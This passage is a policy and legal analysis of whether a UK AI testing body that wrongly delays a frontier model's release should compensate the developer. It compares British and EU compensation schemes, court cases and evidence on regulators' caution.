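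Ministers have a separate power, under section 13, to ban dealings in a whole class of food that may involve an imminent risk to health, and they do not have to compensate owners. The Health Secretary used this power in 1998 after E. coli was found in cheese from one maker, R. A. Duckett. Eastside Cheese, which held a stock of Duckett's cheese, argued in court that council officers could have dealt with the problem under section 9, in which case the owners of sound cheese would have been compensated. A High Court judge agreed that the ban was disproportionate, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 1999. It thought judges should be slow to interfere with a responsible decision that depended on complex scientific evidence.

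A developer could end up in Eastside's position if Parliament gave the testing body a power to hold a single model, with compensation, and gave ministers an emergency power to hold a class of models without compensation. Ministers could then define a class that contained Heron and very little else.

### Suspension notices on goods

The closest UK equivalent to the hold on Heron is a suspension notice under section 14 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*. An enforcement authority, usually a council's trading standards department, needs only "reasonable grounds for suspecting" that goods break a safety rule to forbid a business to supply them for up to six months. The notice must describe the goods, give the grounds for suspicion and explain how to appeal, and ignoring it is a crime. The authority can serve a second notice on the same business for the same goods only if a prosecution or forfeiture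 case is pending when the first runs out.

Section 14(7) makes the authority liable for "any loss or damage caused by reason of the service of the notice" if the goods broke no safety rule and the notice did not result from the claimant's own "neglect or default". It doesn't matter how carefully the authority behaved, so a council could have to pay even if its trading standards officer followed every procedure and relied on a respectable laboratory.

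Anyone with an interest in the goods can claim, which might include a shop that had bought the stock or a lender that held it as security. An arbitrator decides whether the authority must pay and how much. But a trader who agrees to take goods off the shelves after a telephone call has no claim under section 14, because the authority has not issued a notice. A developer that delayed a launch at AISI's request would have the same problem.

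Ministers have used regulations to apply section 14, with changes, to fireworks, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and recreational boats, among other things. The Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 provides separate suspension notices for medical devices, and also provides for compensation. Some software counts as a medical device, so if Pellow's product helped doctors make diagnoses, a mistaken suspension of it might lead to compensation, but a mistaken hold on the model inside it would not.

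Some section 14 claims could be large. In a case reported in 1993, Birmingham City Council had served a suspension notice on Ferrero after a small girl choked to death on part of a toy from a Kinder Surprise egg. Ferrero sought judicial review, but the Court of Appeal said it should have appealed to magistrates under the Act. Ferrero sold the eggs nationally, so if the toy had turned out to comply with the safety rules, the council could have owed compensation for lost sales across the country.

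Councils pay for mistakes under both Acts out of their own budgets, and arbitrators hear disputes in private, so national figures are hard to find. Nobody publishes anything like the FCA's count of its complaint payments. The schemes are probably not used often, since a council that is unsure of its case can ask for voluntary withdrawal first.

### Building sites and poultry farms

Under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, a council that thinks building work breaks planning rules can serve a stop notice, which halts the work while the owner appeals against the council's enforcement notice. The council may have to pay compensation if it withdraws the stop notice, or if the enforcement notice fails for any reason other than the work deserving planning permission. It does not have to pay for stopping work that did break the rules.

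The compensation expressly includes what the owner must pay others for breaking contracts in order to comply. If an AI Act copied this, Northmoor could claim back whatever it had to pay Pellow for late delivery. The owner can't recover losses it could have avoided by answering the council's questions. A similar exclusion for developers would give them a good reason to hand over their test results promptly.

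Under the Animal Health Act 1981, the government pays for property it was right to destroy. When bird flu reaches a farm, officials can condemn the whole flock, but the farmer is entitled to compensation for the healthy birds. The farmer loses them to protect other people's flocks, and the payment shares that loss with the public.

Farmers and the government have disagreed about whether to count the healthy birds when officials condemn a flock or when they slaughter it, by which time more birds might have fallen ill, according to ICLR's summary of the 2024 High Court case. The judge declared the government's policies unlawful, and the government appealed (*Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs v LJ Fairburn*, National Archives). Any scheme for AI models that paid for lost value would also have to fix a valuation date. Buyers would probably value Heron less once they heard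 that the testing body was worried about it, so Northmoor would want a valuation from the day before.

### Money at ministers' discretion

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* is much looser. Under section 30, ministers who block or unwind a deal on security grounds "may, with the consent of the Treasury, give financial assistance", such as a loan, a guarantee, an indemnity or something similar. Nobody has a right to this assistance, and the section sets no test for who deserves it; LetterOne, for instance, received none.

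Ministers can use section 30 to pay compensation only after a final order, which is the permanent kind. They can also freeze a deal temporarily while they investigate, but section 30 doesn't cover losses from that delay. A 30-day hold looks much more like the temporary freeze, so a law copied from section 30 wouldn't let even a sympathetic minister compensate Northmoor.

The section shows how Parliament can prepare for large payments. The Treasury agrees to the payments, which do not come out of a small regulator's budget. If the total reaches £100 million in a financial year, ministers must report it to the House of Commons.

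### Serious breaches in EU law

EU law has no general scheme to compensate businesses for mistaken decisions, but a business can claim damages from an EU institution that broke the law. It must show that the institution broke a rule meant to protect parties like it, that the breach was "sufficiently serious", and that the breach directly caused its loss. If the institution had wide discretion, the breach is serious enough only if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of that discretion. Breaking the rule may be serious enough in itself if the institution had little or no discretion.

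English courts used the same test when people sued the government for breaking EU law. The fishing companies in *Factortame* eventually received about £55 million. Parliament ended such claims for new events when the UK left the EU. It could write a similar test into an AI Act.

The best-known cases involve mergers that the European Commission blocked. Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, had already bought nearly all the shares in its rival Legrand through a public offer when the Commission prohibited the merger in October 2001. A year later, the EU court annulled the decision, partly because the Commission had not clearly told Schneider about one of its main objections. Schneider sold Legrand and claimed about €1.7 billion in compensation.

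In 2007 the court held that denying Schneider a proper chance to reply was a sufficiently serious breach. It awarded Schneider the costs of taking part in the Commission's second investigation, and two-thirds of the price cut Schneider had given Legrand's buyer in return for postponing the sale. In 2009 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck out the compensation for the price cut because it thought the loss came from Schneider's own decision to go through with the sale when it could still have withdrawn. Schneider was left with compensation only for its costs in the second investigation, about €50,000.

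United Parcel Service (UPS) lost for a similar reason. The Commission blocked its takeover of the delivery company TNT in 2013 after relying on an economic model whose final version it had not shown to UPS. The courts annulled the decision, and UPS claimed about €1.7 billion in compensation. In 2022 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, accepted that withholding the model was a serious breach. But it rejected the claim because UPS had not proved that the Commission would have approved the deal if it had shared the model, and had given up on the takeover soon after the decision. An appeal failed in December 2023.

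UPS's complaint was very similar to Northmoor's in the unlawful version. The EU court would probably find a serious breach there too, but Northmoor would still have to prove that seeing the test results would have led to Heron's release.

ASL, an aviation company that had agreed to take over TNT's airline as part of the UPS deal, also sued. The General Court rejected its claim on the same day because the right to see the evidence belonged to UPS. Pellow would have the same difficulty under this test, because the testing body owed the hearing to Northmoor.

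The tour operator MyTravel lost its claim for damages because its case did not meet the test of seriousness. In 1999 the Commission blocked its bid for a rival, First Choice. The court annulled the decision in 2002 in unusually critical terms, finding a series of errors in the Commission's economic reasoning, and MyTravel claimed about £518 million. In 2008 the court rejected the claim, reasoning that if every clear mistake in a merger case could lead to damages, the Commission might become too cautious to do its job, against the public interest. It also allowed for the complexity of predicting a market and the tight deadlines of merger control. A testing body with a few days to assess a new model could make the same arguments.

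Artegodan, a German drug company, lost a smaller claim. The Commission withdrew permission for its appetite suppressant in 2000, and the courts later ruled that the Commission had no power to do so. Artegodan asked for about €1.4 million, but the General Court rejected the claim in 2010 and the Court of Justice rejected an appeal in 2012. The claim failed because the rules dividing powers between the Commission and national governments did not exist mainly to protect drug companies, and because the Commission's other mistakes were excusable when the law was complicated and there was little precedent. For years, the first officials to use a power over frontier models could also defend their mistakes by pointing to complicated law and a lack of precedent.

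### Illumina and Grail

A newer case will test whether a regulator has to pay when it plainly had no power to act. Illumina, an American company that makes gene-sequencing machines, bought Grail, which develops blood tests for cancer. Out-Law News' *European Commission not authorised to prohibit takeover of Grail by Illumina* explains that Grail was not active on EU markets. The deal was too small in Europe for the Commission to review in the ordinary way, but it did so after accepting referrals from national competition authorities that couldn't have examined the deal under their own laws.

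According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* (2024), Illumina had already completed the purchase when the Commission blocked it in September 2022. Illumina had to give Grail up, spun it off as a separate listed company in June 2024, and lost billions of dollars on its investment. On 3 September 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction. EU Reporter's *Commission withdraws several decisions in the Illumina/GRAIL case* reports that the Commission then withdrew the decisions that depended on the referrals.

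Illumina did avoid paying a fine of €432 million for completing the deal too early. It had given guarantees instead of cash while it appealed, so withdrawing the fine cancelled a debt. Illumina's 2025 annual report shows a resulting gain of $481 million in 2024. According to the report, Illumina also had to provide Grail with enough cash for two and a half years when the companies separated, and shareholders sued Illumina's directors for completing the purchase. One group settled for no payment.

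Grail, not Illumina, brought the damages claim that has reached the EU courts. *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal* (Crofts, 2026) reported that Grail filed it on 1 April 2026. That was less than three weeks before five years had passed since the Commission accepted the referrals. Five years is the usual time limit for such claims, which may explain the date. *Grail seeks €33m in compensation from EU over Illumina deal* (MLex, 2026) gives the amount as €33 million plus interest, for what Grail calls "actual and certain damage". The court had not ruled as of early December 2026.

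Grail had also challenged the temporary measures that the Commission imposed while reviewing the deal. The court decided that it no longer needed to rule, because the Commission had withdrawn the measures (EUR-Lex, *Order of the General Court of 13 January 2025*, 2025). A developer might likewise get no judgment if a testing body withdraws its hold before the hearing.

Grail can argue that the breach was serious because the Commission had no discretion to give itself jurisdiction. The Commission can reply that exceeding its powers did not lead to damages in *Artegodan*, and that the General Court agreed with its reading of the referral rules in 2022, which makes the mistake hard to call grave. If Illumina sued, the Commission would also argue that Illumina would have lost Grail anyway, because the American competition regulator had also ordered it to sell the company.

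### What each scheme would pay for Heron

The table shows how each scheme would have applied to Heron if Parliament had copied it into an AI Act. It uses the earlier estimate that the 30-day hold cost Northmoor £9 million, or £300,000 a day, with no rival until the summer. For the closure scheme, the assumed court hearing date is 5 March.

| Scheme | Unlawful version | Mistaken version | Bad-faith version |
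|---|---|---|---|
| Seized food | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Emergency closure | £1.5m if the court finds no danger, nothing if it does | Nothing | £1.5m, and Heron goes on sale on 6 March |
| Suspension notice on goods | £9m if Heron met the safety rules, nothing if it did not | £9m | £9m |
| Financial assistance under section 30 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU test of serious breach | Nothing, unless a fair hearing would have ended the hold sooner | Nothing | Up to £9m |

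The seized food scheme pays so little because it measures loss as a fall in the item's value. A cheese that sits in a store for three weeks loses value, and its owner can sell it only once. Northmoor can sell access to Heron repeatedly, and the customers who waited are about to buy it, so on 31 March Heron is worth at least as much as it would have been without the hold. Northmoor has lost March's income, but that is not a fall in Heron's value.

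If a rival launched on 11 March, Northmoor would lose £5.4 million of margin on later sales but gain £3.6 million from sales that customers had postponed, so Heron's value at the end of March would be £1.8 million lower. The total loss in that example was £16.2 million.

The closure scheme pays nothing in the mistaken version because the court would hear the case before the testers find the fault. On 5 March the testers still trust their equipment, so a magistrate who sees a result suggesting that Heron can attack computer networks will probably be satisfied that the risk is real. That finding ends the right to compensation, and the scheme's wording leaves no obvious way to reopen the question when the testers find the fault on 29 March.

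The suspension notice scheme is the only one in the table that pays for the mistaken version. It also gives the opposite result from human rights law. If Heron was dangerous and the procedure was unfair, Northmoor might get human rights damages but could not get compensation under a copy of section 14.

### A model worth millions a day

Most claims for seized food or suspended goods are small because the loss is limited to the value of the goods, such as £20,000 for a batch of cheese. Many of the businesses are also small, and section 9 of the food Act covers only the food itself. A council can therefore usually afford to compensate a business for a mistaken hold.

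A model has no stock to limit the size of the claim. Section 14 allows a notice to last six months, which could be Heron's entire commercial life. At a margin of £600,000 a day, 180 days would cost Northmoor £108 million, and it could not make up the lost sales later because a newer model would have replaced Heron. Compensation for one notice could then exceed the amount that ministers must report to Parliament under section 30. If Northmoor had also held back its launch in other countries, it could at least argue that "any loss or damage" in section 14 covers its worldwide loss, which was £180 million for a single month.

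Parliament could reduce the amounts by limiting claims to UK sales, paying nothing for the first ten days and capping the daily rate. With a cap of £200,000 a day, Northmoor would receive £4 million for the remaining twenty days of its hold. The ten unpaid days would give the testers time to check an alarming result, and the cap would let the Treasury estimate the worst case in advance. Smaller developers would recover nearly all their losses from the eleventh day on, since few would reach the cap.

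Deciding whether a model was safe would be much harder. Section 14 works because there is usually a definite answer to whether a product meets a safety rule. A laboratory can test whether a part comes off a toy under a certain force, and an arbitrator can send the toy to another laboratory. A frontier model that fails to break into a network in one test may succeed when a more skilled person asks it in a different way. Further tests can prove that the model is dangerous, but repeated failures to break in can't really prove that it is safe.

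In the mistaken version, Northmoor is lucky that the testers admit their error in a letter. More often, the testing body would still believe its result and the developer would dispute it. Section 14 does not expressly state who must prove whether the goods broke a rule, though a claimant normally has to prove its own case. Developers would hardly ever be paid if they had to prove that their models were safe, but if the testing body had to prove that each model was dangerous, it would have to pay for many holds that most people would consider sensible.

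The law could avoid this problem by defining the safety rule as a score in a published test. The arbitrator would then only have to decide whether the model, properly tested, was over the limit. Developers would know what they had to pass, but they could train a model to do well in that test. The testing body would also have to pay if it delayed a model because of a danger the test did not measure.

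## Whether liability would make a testing body reluctant to delay a launch

One objection to copying the suspension notice scheme is that a testing body that has to pay for unnecessary holds may stop ordering holds, including those the public needs. Judges gave this reason for sparing public bodies from having to pay in cases as different as those over the price of Valium and MyTravel's failed takeover. Lawyers call this the chilling effect and have often treated it as obvious. For a body that tests frontier models, the effect depends on what the body would lose by holding a model and what it would lose by letting the model go on sale.

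### The calculation

Suppose for the moment that the body cares only about its own losses. It will order a hold when the first of these is smaller than the second:

Cost of holding = w × L × s

Cost of not holding = h × B

Here w is the chance that the hold is wrong because the model is safe, L is the developer's loss, and s is the share of that loss the body must pay. The chance that the model does serious harm if it goes on sale is h, and B is the blame the body would then bear, measured as the amount of money it would pay to avoid the inquiry, the resignations and the headlines.

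On 1 March the testers have a worrying result for Heron that they do not fully trust. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that Heron is dangerous and, if it is, a one in four chance that criminals will use it for a serious attack within the month. There is then an 80 per cent chance that a hold is unnecessary, and a 5 per cent chance of an attack without one. Assume the body would pay £100 million to avoid the blame for an attack. If it must cover the whole of Northmoor's £9 million loss from an unnecessary hold, holding Heron costs it £7.2 million on average and not holding costs it £5 million, so it lets Heron go on sale.

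The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, so £9 million is about seven weeks' funding. The annual accounts of its parent department, DSIT (2026), report that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. If a body of that size wrongly delayed two models a year on Heron's scale and paid in full, it would lose over a quarter of its budget. Northmoor's worldwide loss of £180 million would take nearly three years' funding. The government announced another £120 million for AISI in October, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't give the period it covers. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American equivalent at about an eighth of AISI's, which would not cover Heron's loss for one month.

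The next table repeats the calculation under different payment rules. The last column shows how likely the danger must be before the body orders the hold, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Who pays if Heron turns out to be safe | Cost to the body | The body holds Heron if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| The body, in full | £9m | 26% |
| The body, after ten unpaid days and with a cap of £200,000 a day | £4m | 14% |
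| The Treasury, with a tenth from the body | £0.9m | 3% |
| The body, but only if it was seriously at fault (assume one case in 20) | £0.45m on average | 2% |
| The Treasury in full, or nobody because the body has an immunity | Nothing | 0% |

The first row comes from setting the two expected costs equal. If d is the chance that the model is dangerous, holding it costs the body (1 − d) × £9 million, and releasing it costs d × ¼ × £100 million. These are equal when d is 9/34, or about 26 per cent.

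None of these thresholds is necessarily right for the public. Suppose an attack would cost hospitals and other victims £200 million. Someone who counted the victims' losses and Northmoor's equally would hold Heron whenever the chance of danger was above about 15 per cent. At 20 per cent, a body that pays in full releases Heron when it should hold it. An immune body holds Heron too readily. At 1 per cent, it costs Northmoor £9 million to avoid an expected harm of £500,000.

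The capped scheme comes closest to 15 per cent, but that depends on the figures chosen. If the body minded being blamed for an attack as much as the victims minded the attack itself, compensating the developer in full would give exactly the public's answer. The body becomes too reluctant to delay a launch when it bears all of the developer's loss but only part of everyone else's. Ordinary law already tends to produce this imbalance, since after *Poole* a body that failed to stop an attack would rarely owe the victims anything.

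The fourth row also differs in how a testing body can reduce what it pays. Under a scheme like section 14 of the Consumer Protection Act, where a council pays however careful it was, the body can cut its bill mainly by ordering fewer holds, because even good testers will hold some harmless models. If it pays only when seriously at fault, it can cut its bill by checking its equipment and listening to the developer. The argument that liability discourages holds is therefore much stronger against no-fault compensation than against claims that require serious fault. However, the £450,000 figure leaves out legal fees and the years an honest body might spend defending itself, as the Bank of England did over BCCI.

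The calculation also assumes that the body must either order a hold or do nothing, when it could instead informally ask Northmoor to wait. The body would owe nothing under section 14 or a cross-undertaking for making a request, so if it feared having to pay, it might order fewer holds and make more requests.

### What the courts assume

Judges usually reason without figures about whether liability would make regulators reluctant to act, as Lord Mance did in *Sinaloa Gold*. The UK Supreme Court considered the question more fully nine years later in a dispute about legal costs, *Competition and Markets Authority v Flynn Pharma Ltd and another* (2022), known as *Flynn*.

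In December 2016 the CMA, the competition regulator, fined Pfizer and Flynn almost £90 million for charging too much for phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. The Competition Appeal Tribunal set aside the finding that the companies had abused their market position, and ordered the CMA to pay part of their costs. The CMA appealed, arguing that such orders could make watchdogs more cautious even when they had acted reasonably, according to City AM's *UK competitions watchdog told to cover pharma firms’ costs after investigation failed*. The Court of Appeal agreed that a public body that loses should normally pay none of the other side's costs unless it has behaved unreasonably.

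The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Rose accepted that the risk of a chilling effect is an important factor, but said a court can't assume one merely because the losing side is a public body. The court has to consider the particular body and the kind of decision, and the tribunal that hears the cases is best placed to do that.

*Chilling CMA enforcement or deterring meritorious appeals?* (2022), an account of the judgment by the law firm Bristows, sets out Lady Rose's reasons for thinking that the CMA would not be deterred. The CMA can in effect set the costs it pays against the fines it collects, and it takes far fewer decisions than the councils, police forces and disciplinary bodies that had won protection in earlier cases. Although the tribunal had been making the CMA pay costs for years, the CMA had just opened investigations into Google and Apple, two of the companies best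 able to fight back. Bristows adds that it opened further cases in 2022 against Amazon, Meta and others. Lady Rose thought it right for the CMA to face the discipline of paying when its decision proves unfounded, and cited judicial review cases in which judges had said that the risk of costs encourages better decisions.

The answers to the same questions are mixed for a testing body. Like the CMA, it would take few decisions, mostly about very large companies, but it would probably have little or no income from fines. It would also regulate a handful of developers. The tribunal has sometimes refused to make Ofcom pay costs, partly because companies in a closely regulated industry can treat appeals as a cost of doing business, and that describes frontier developers fairly well. The New Law Journal reported that some regulators keep their protection after *Flynn*, including the Solicitors Regulation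 Authority, which disciplines solicitors.

More importantly, *Flynn* was about legal costs. The London Metal Exchange asked for £250,000 after the OFT's mistaken ban. Northmoor's lost month is worth £9 million, 36 times as much, and a testing body that would not be deterred by the smaller sum might well hesitate if it risked having to pay the larger one.

The Sunday trading cases are a better guide to large sums. About 100 injunctions ended soon after councils had to promise to cover the stores' losses, as we would expect if liability deters public bodies, though a few councils may have welcomed the excuse because the ban was unpopular. HMRC, by contrast, went ahead against the payroll company despite the unlimited undertaking. But HMRC is enormous and collects the nation's taxes, while a council facing a national chain of shops had a small budget and no share in the proceeds. A testing body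 with £66 million a year that took on a frontier developer would be much more like the council.

### The Law Commission's missing figures

In 2008, a Law Commission consultation paper proposed a new right to compensation from public bodies, which could have tested whether liability makes them reluctant to act. The project, described in the Law Commission's *Administrative Redress*, aimed to balance fairness to citizens against protection for public bodies and their funds. The right would have applied in both judicial review and ordinary claims. Claimants would have had to show "serious fault", meaning conduct far below what could be expected in the circumstances. The activity also had to be "truly public", and the law behind it had to confer a benefit on the claimant. Cornford (2009) examined all three tests in *Administrative Redress*, an article on the consultation paper.

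Northmoor would have gained little. In the mistaken version, nobody was seriously at fault. In the unlawful version, ordering a hold without hearing the developer might count as serious fault, but a judge would probably find that Parliament created the power to benefit the public and not developers, which is roughly why the Jains lost. A hold ordered in bad faith would meet the fault test, but Northmoor could already sue over that.

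The proposal would have placed a much lighter burden on public bodies than section 14 places on a trading standards department. Even so, the Commission concluded in May 2010 that it could not take the proposal further, although there were good arguments for reform. Local Government Lawyer attributes this to the level of opposition, particularly from the government, and to a lack of data on what public bodies already paid in compensation.

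The Commission recommended that departments publish the figures. After two departments ran a pilot, the government decided not to require the rest to include them in their annual accounts. The figures would have helped to show whether bodies that pay more compensation also use their powers less. Totals alone could not have settled the question, because a low figure might mean that a body rarely makes mistakes or that it is too frightened to act.

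### Doctors, soldiers and police

The best measurements of defensive behaviour come from American medicine. In *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005), Studdert, Mello, Sage and colleagues surveyed specialists in Pennsylvania, where the cost of malpractice insurance had risen sharply. Of the 824 who replied, 93 per cent said they practised defensively, for instance by ordering unnecessary tests. That figure may be too high, because doctors who wanted limits on lawsuits had some reason to report defensive practice.

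Studies of doctors' behaviour find a smaller effect. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared elderly patients with serious heart disease in US states that had limited malpractice claims and states that had not. Hospital spending fell by 5 to 9 per cent where the limits directly reduced what doctors might owe, and patients did no worse.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses a neater comparison. Active-duty American soldiers could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their families could, as could soldiers treated in civilian hospitals. Immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. The federal government pays these claims, not the military doctors. If the possibility of a claim still affects the doctors, having the Treasury pay for holds would probably not completely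 remove testers' reluctance to delay a launch, despite what the last row of the table implies. Testers may dislike lawyers scrutinising their work even when somebody else pays.

These studies are a better guide to the size of the effect than to its direction. Doctors who fear being sued do more, because patients sue over missed diagnoses and hardly ever over unnecessary scans, whereas a testing body that had to pay for holds would have a reason to do less. The five per cent figure is also an average over ordinary decisions by insured or protected doctors, none of whom puts a seventh of the hospital's budget at risk when treating one patient.

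The police are a closer comparison, because caution can lead an officer to intervene less, by stopping fewer people. But officers seldom pay damages themselves. *Police Indemnification* (Schwartz, 2014) collected records from 81 American police forces and found that officers had paid 0.02 per cent of the more than $730 million that went to people who brought civil rights claims, while their employers had paid almost all the rest.

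Publicity seems to deter officials much more than a bill that their employer pays. *Policing the Police* (Devi and Fryer, 2020) examined official investigations of American police forces. In five cities where the investigation followed a death that had caused national outrage, crime rose afterwards, and Devi and Fryer estimated almost 900 additional homicides. Crime fell slightly after investigations that followed no such outcry. They suspected that officers in the five cities had stopped doing much of their work. In Chicago, recorded contacts between police and public fell by almost 90 per cent in a month, though the city also introduced longer forms for recording stops at about that time.

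Bank supervision is closer to the work of a testing body but harder to study. British financial regulators have had statutory immunity since the 1980s, so there is no recent period without it to compare with the present.

### Blame for harm and the drug lag

All this assumes that regulators need encouragement to act, but critics of medicines regulation have argued for half a century that regulators are already too inclined to delay. A regulator that approves a dangerous drug will see its victims on television, but it will rarely hear about the patients who died because it delayed a good one, since nobody can tell who they were.

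Frances Kelsey, an American official, refused to approve thalidomide in the early 1960s, and President Kennedy gave her a medal after the drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. Congress tightened the rules on drug approval in 1962. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, calculated that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from around 40 a year to about 16. The fall had begun before 1962, so the new rules do not explain all of it, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless.

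*Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs were on sale only in Britain as only in the US, a gap that became known as the drug lag. For most of that time, British companies submitted their drugs to an expert committee by agreement, much as developers submit models to AISI now.

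The United States later dealt with the lag by charging drug companies fees from 1992. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, used the money to hire more reviewers and committed to deadlines for faster decisions. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2008) estimates that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It estimates that drugs that reached the market in this period, and that the FDA or their makers later withdrew as unsafe, caused the loss of at most 56,000. Both estimates rest on strong assumptions, but they suggest that the old system was too slow. The United States sped it up without giving companies a right to damages.

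AISI already gets blamed for harms it had no power to stop. In a Commons debate in May 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that its pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from producing over three million sexualised images. A body with the power to delay releases could expect far more blame. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI told the Prime Minister in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". Officials who had put that in writing and then allowed the release of a model that attacked a hospital would face hard questions from a select committee.

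The table's 0 per cent threshold may therefore be roughly right for an immune body. The best argument for some liability is that it would raise the threshold. If the body had to pay a tenth of the loss, it would at least ask whether a 1 per cent suspicion justified the delay.

But the comparison with medicines is weaker than it looks. The patients harmed by the FDA's delays were scattered and did not know they had been harmed, whereas Northmoor knows exactly when its hold began, employs lobbyists and can telephone ministers. Smaller victims, such as Pellow's surgeries, are more like the patients. A deadline might also correct an overcautious body more cheaply than damages would. If a hold lapsed after ten days unless the body produced better evidence, Northmoor would avoid most of its loss. Emergency closure notices for kitchens work similarly, lapsing after three days without an application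 to court.

### Access to models and skipping the UK

An immunity clause could not remove a UK testing body's other reasons to hesitate. AISI depends on developers' goodwill for early access to their models, and it learned in September 2026 that this arrangement was fragile.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and that access resumed only after 17 days. According to an AISI letter from the same month, quoted in The Indian Express, no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the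 permanence of any outcome".

The risk that British testers will be shut out can be added to the calculation. Suppose a hold on Heron carries a 10 per cent chance that Northmoor, or its government, will shut them out for a year, and that the body would give up its whole annual budget of £66 million to avoid this. That adds £6.6 million to the cost of the hold, whether or not Heron is dangerous. A body with complete immunity would then hold Heron only if the chance of danger was above 26 per cent, the same threshold as for a body that pays Northmoor in full and does not face this risk. The 10 per cent is a guess, since nobody has tried holding an American model. It would have to fall to about 1 per cent for its effect to be as small as that of paying a tenth of Northmoor's loss.

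An Act could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them in the UK, so that the testing body no longer needed their goodwill. But the Act could not override an American order forbidding developers to comply, and they could also leave the UK out of a launch, at least for a while.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 7 per cent came out later in the UK than in the US, or not at all in the UK. The equivalent figure for the EU was 11 per cent. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases, a total that seems to count the UK and the EU separately, mainly to regulation. Most of the rest had causes such as a shortage of computing power or a lack of language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier,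 particularly for models that handle images, sound and video.

The researchers inferred the reasons from public sources, and companies like to blame regulators for delays that also have commercial causes. GovAI also notes that the report has not had formal peer review. Even so, the findings give a UK body reason for both concern and reassurance. British and European data protection law are broadly similar, yet companies held back more in the EU. The researchers attribute this to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules there. Developers apparently respond to a regulator's behaviour as well as to the law itself. If a testing body ordered holds unpredictably, the UK could lose more launches than the holds themselves delayed.

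However, the UK never had to wait for a model that was leading the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was in first place. Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. The researchers now think that American national security policy may be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The Fable 5 shutdown supports this view. In June, a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That early access did not keep either model available in Britain.

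John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should weigh delays to model access when they design AI rules. Compensation could help, because a developer that knew it would be paid for a needless hold might be readier to launch in the UK and to hand over its model early. But a payment of £9 million is unlikely to sway a company that earns £20 million a day worldwide, as Northmoor does in the earlier example. It would probably care more about how long a hold could last and how quickly it could get a hearing. Developers also accept delay when they judge it necessary. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was putting off the next stage of its latest model by six weeks, longer than the hold on Heron, to make it safer.

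### One body that tests and another that decides

The Business Committee's plan to keep AISI separate from the new regulator would change who has a reason to hesitate.

If the regulator pays Northmoor in full and AISI pays nothing, AISI's testers can report what they find without worrying about compensation. On the figures used earlier, they report a 20 per cent chance of danger, and the regulator, which holds a model only above 26 per cent, allows Heron's release. If Heron is then used in an attack, AISI can point to its warning. The regulator will anticipate this and may ask AISI for another round of tests before every decision, using up the days when a hold would be most useful.

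AISI might respond by exaggerating. Testers who believe that the regulator ignores anything below 26 per cent, and who remember Dodds's complaint, have a reason to report 20 per cent as 30. Once the regulator suspects this, it will discount all their figures, including those reported honestly. The separation can therefore protect the testers' independence while making their advice less useful.

If the regulator has immunity and AISI doesn't, the regulator will order a hold on slight evidence, while the testers will have to worry about being sued. A careful tester might then leave a doubtful finding out of the report, or qualify it so heavily that readers overlook it. This would be a worse effect than making the regulator reluctant, since AISI is mainly useful for noticing early and uncertain signs of danger. It would also be harder to detect, because nobody outside AISI would know what the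 report had left out.

Ministers could be deterred too. If the Treasury paid, the government would bear the cost of any strict limit it set, and a minister might loosen the limit to save money or to please Washington. AISI may soon be closer to this pressure, because the government has said it will move the institute from DSIT into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Testers who work for the Prime Minister's department might find it awkward to report a danger in an American model during a trade negotiation, even if no court could make them pay.

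Parliament could require AISI to publish its estimate, together with the regulator's reasons, once a hold had ended. Neither body could then easily blame the other. But testers who gave an estimate of 20 per cent would know that Northmoor's lawyers would read it by April.
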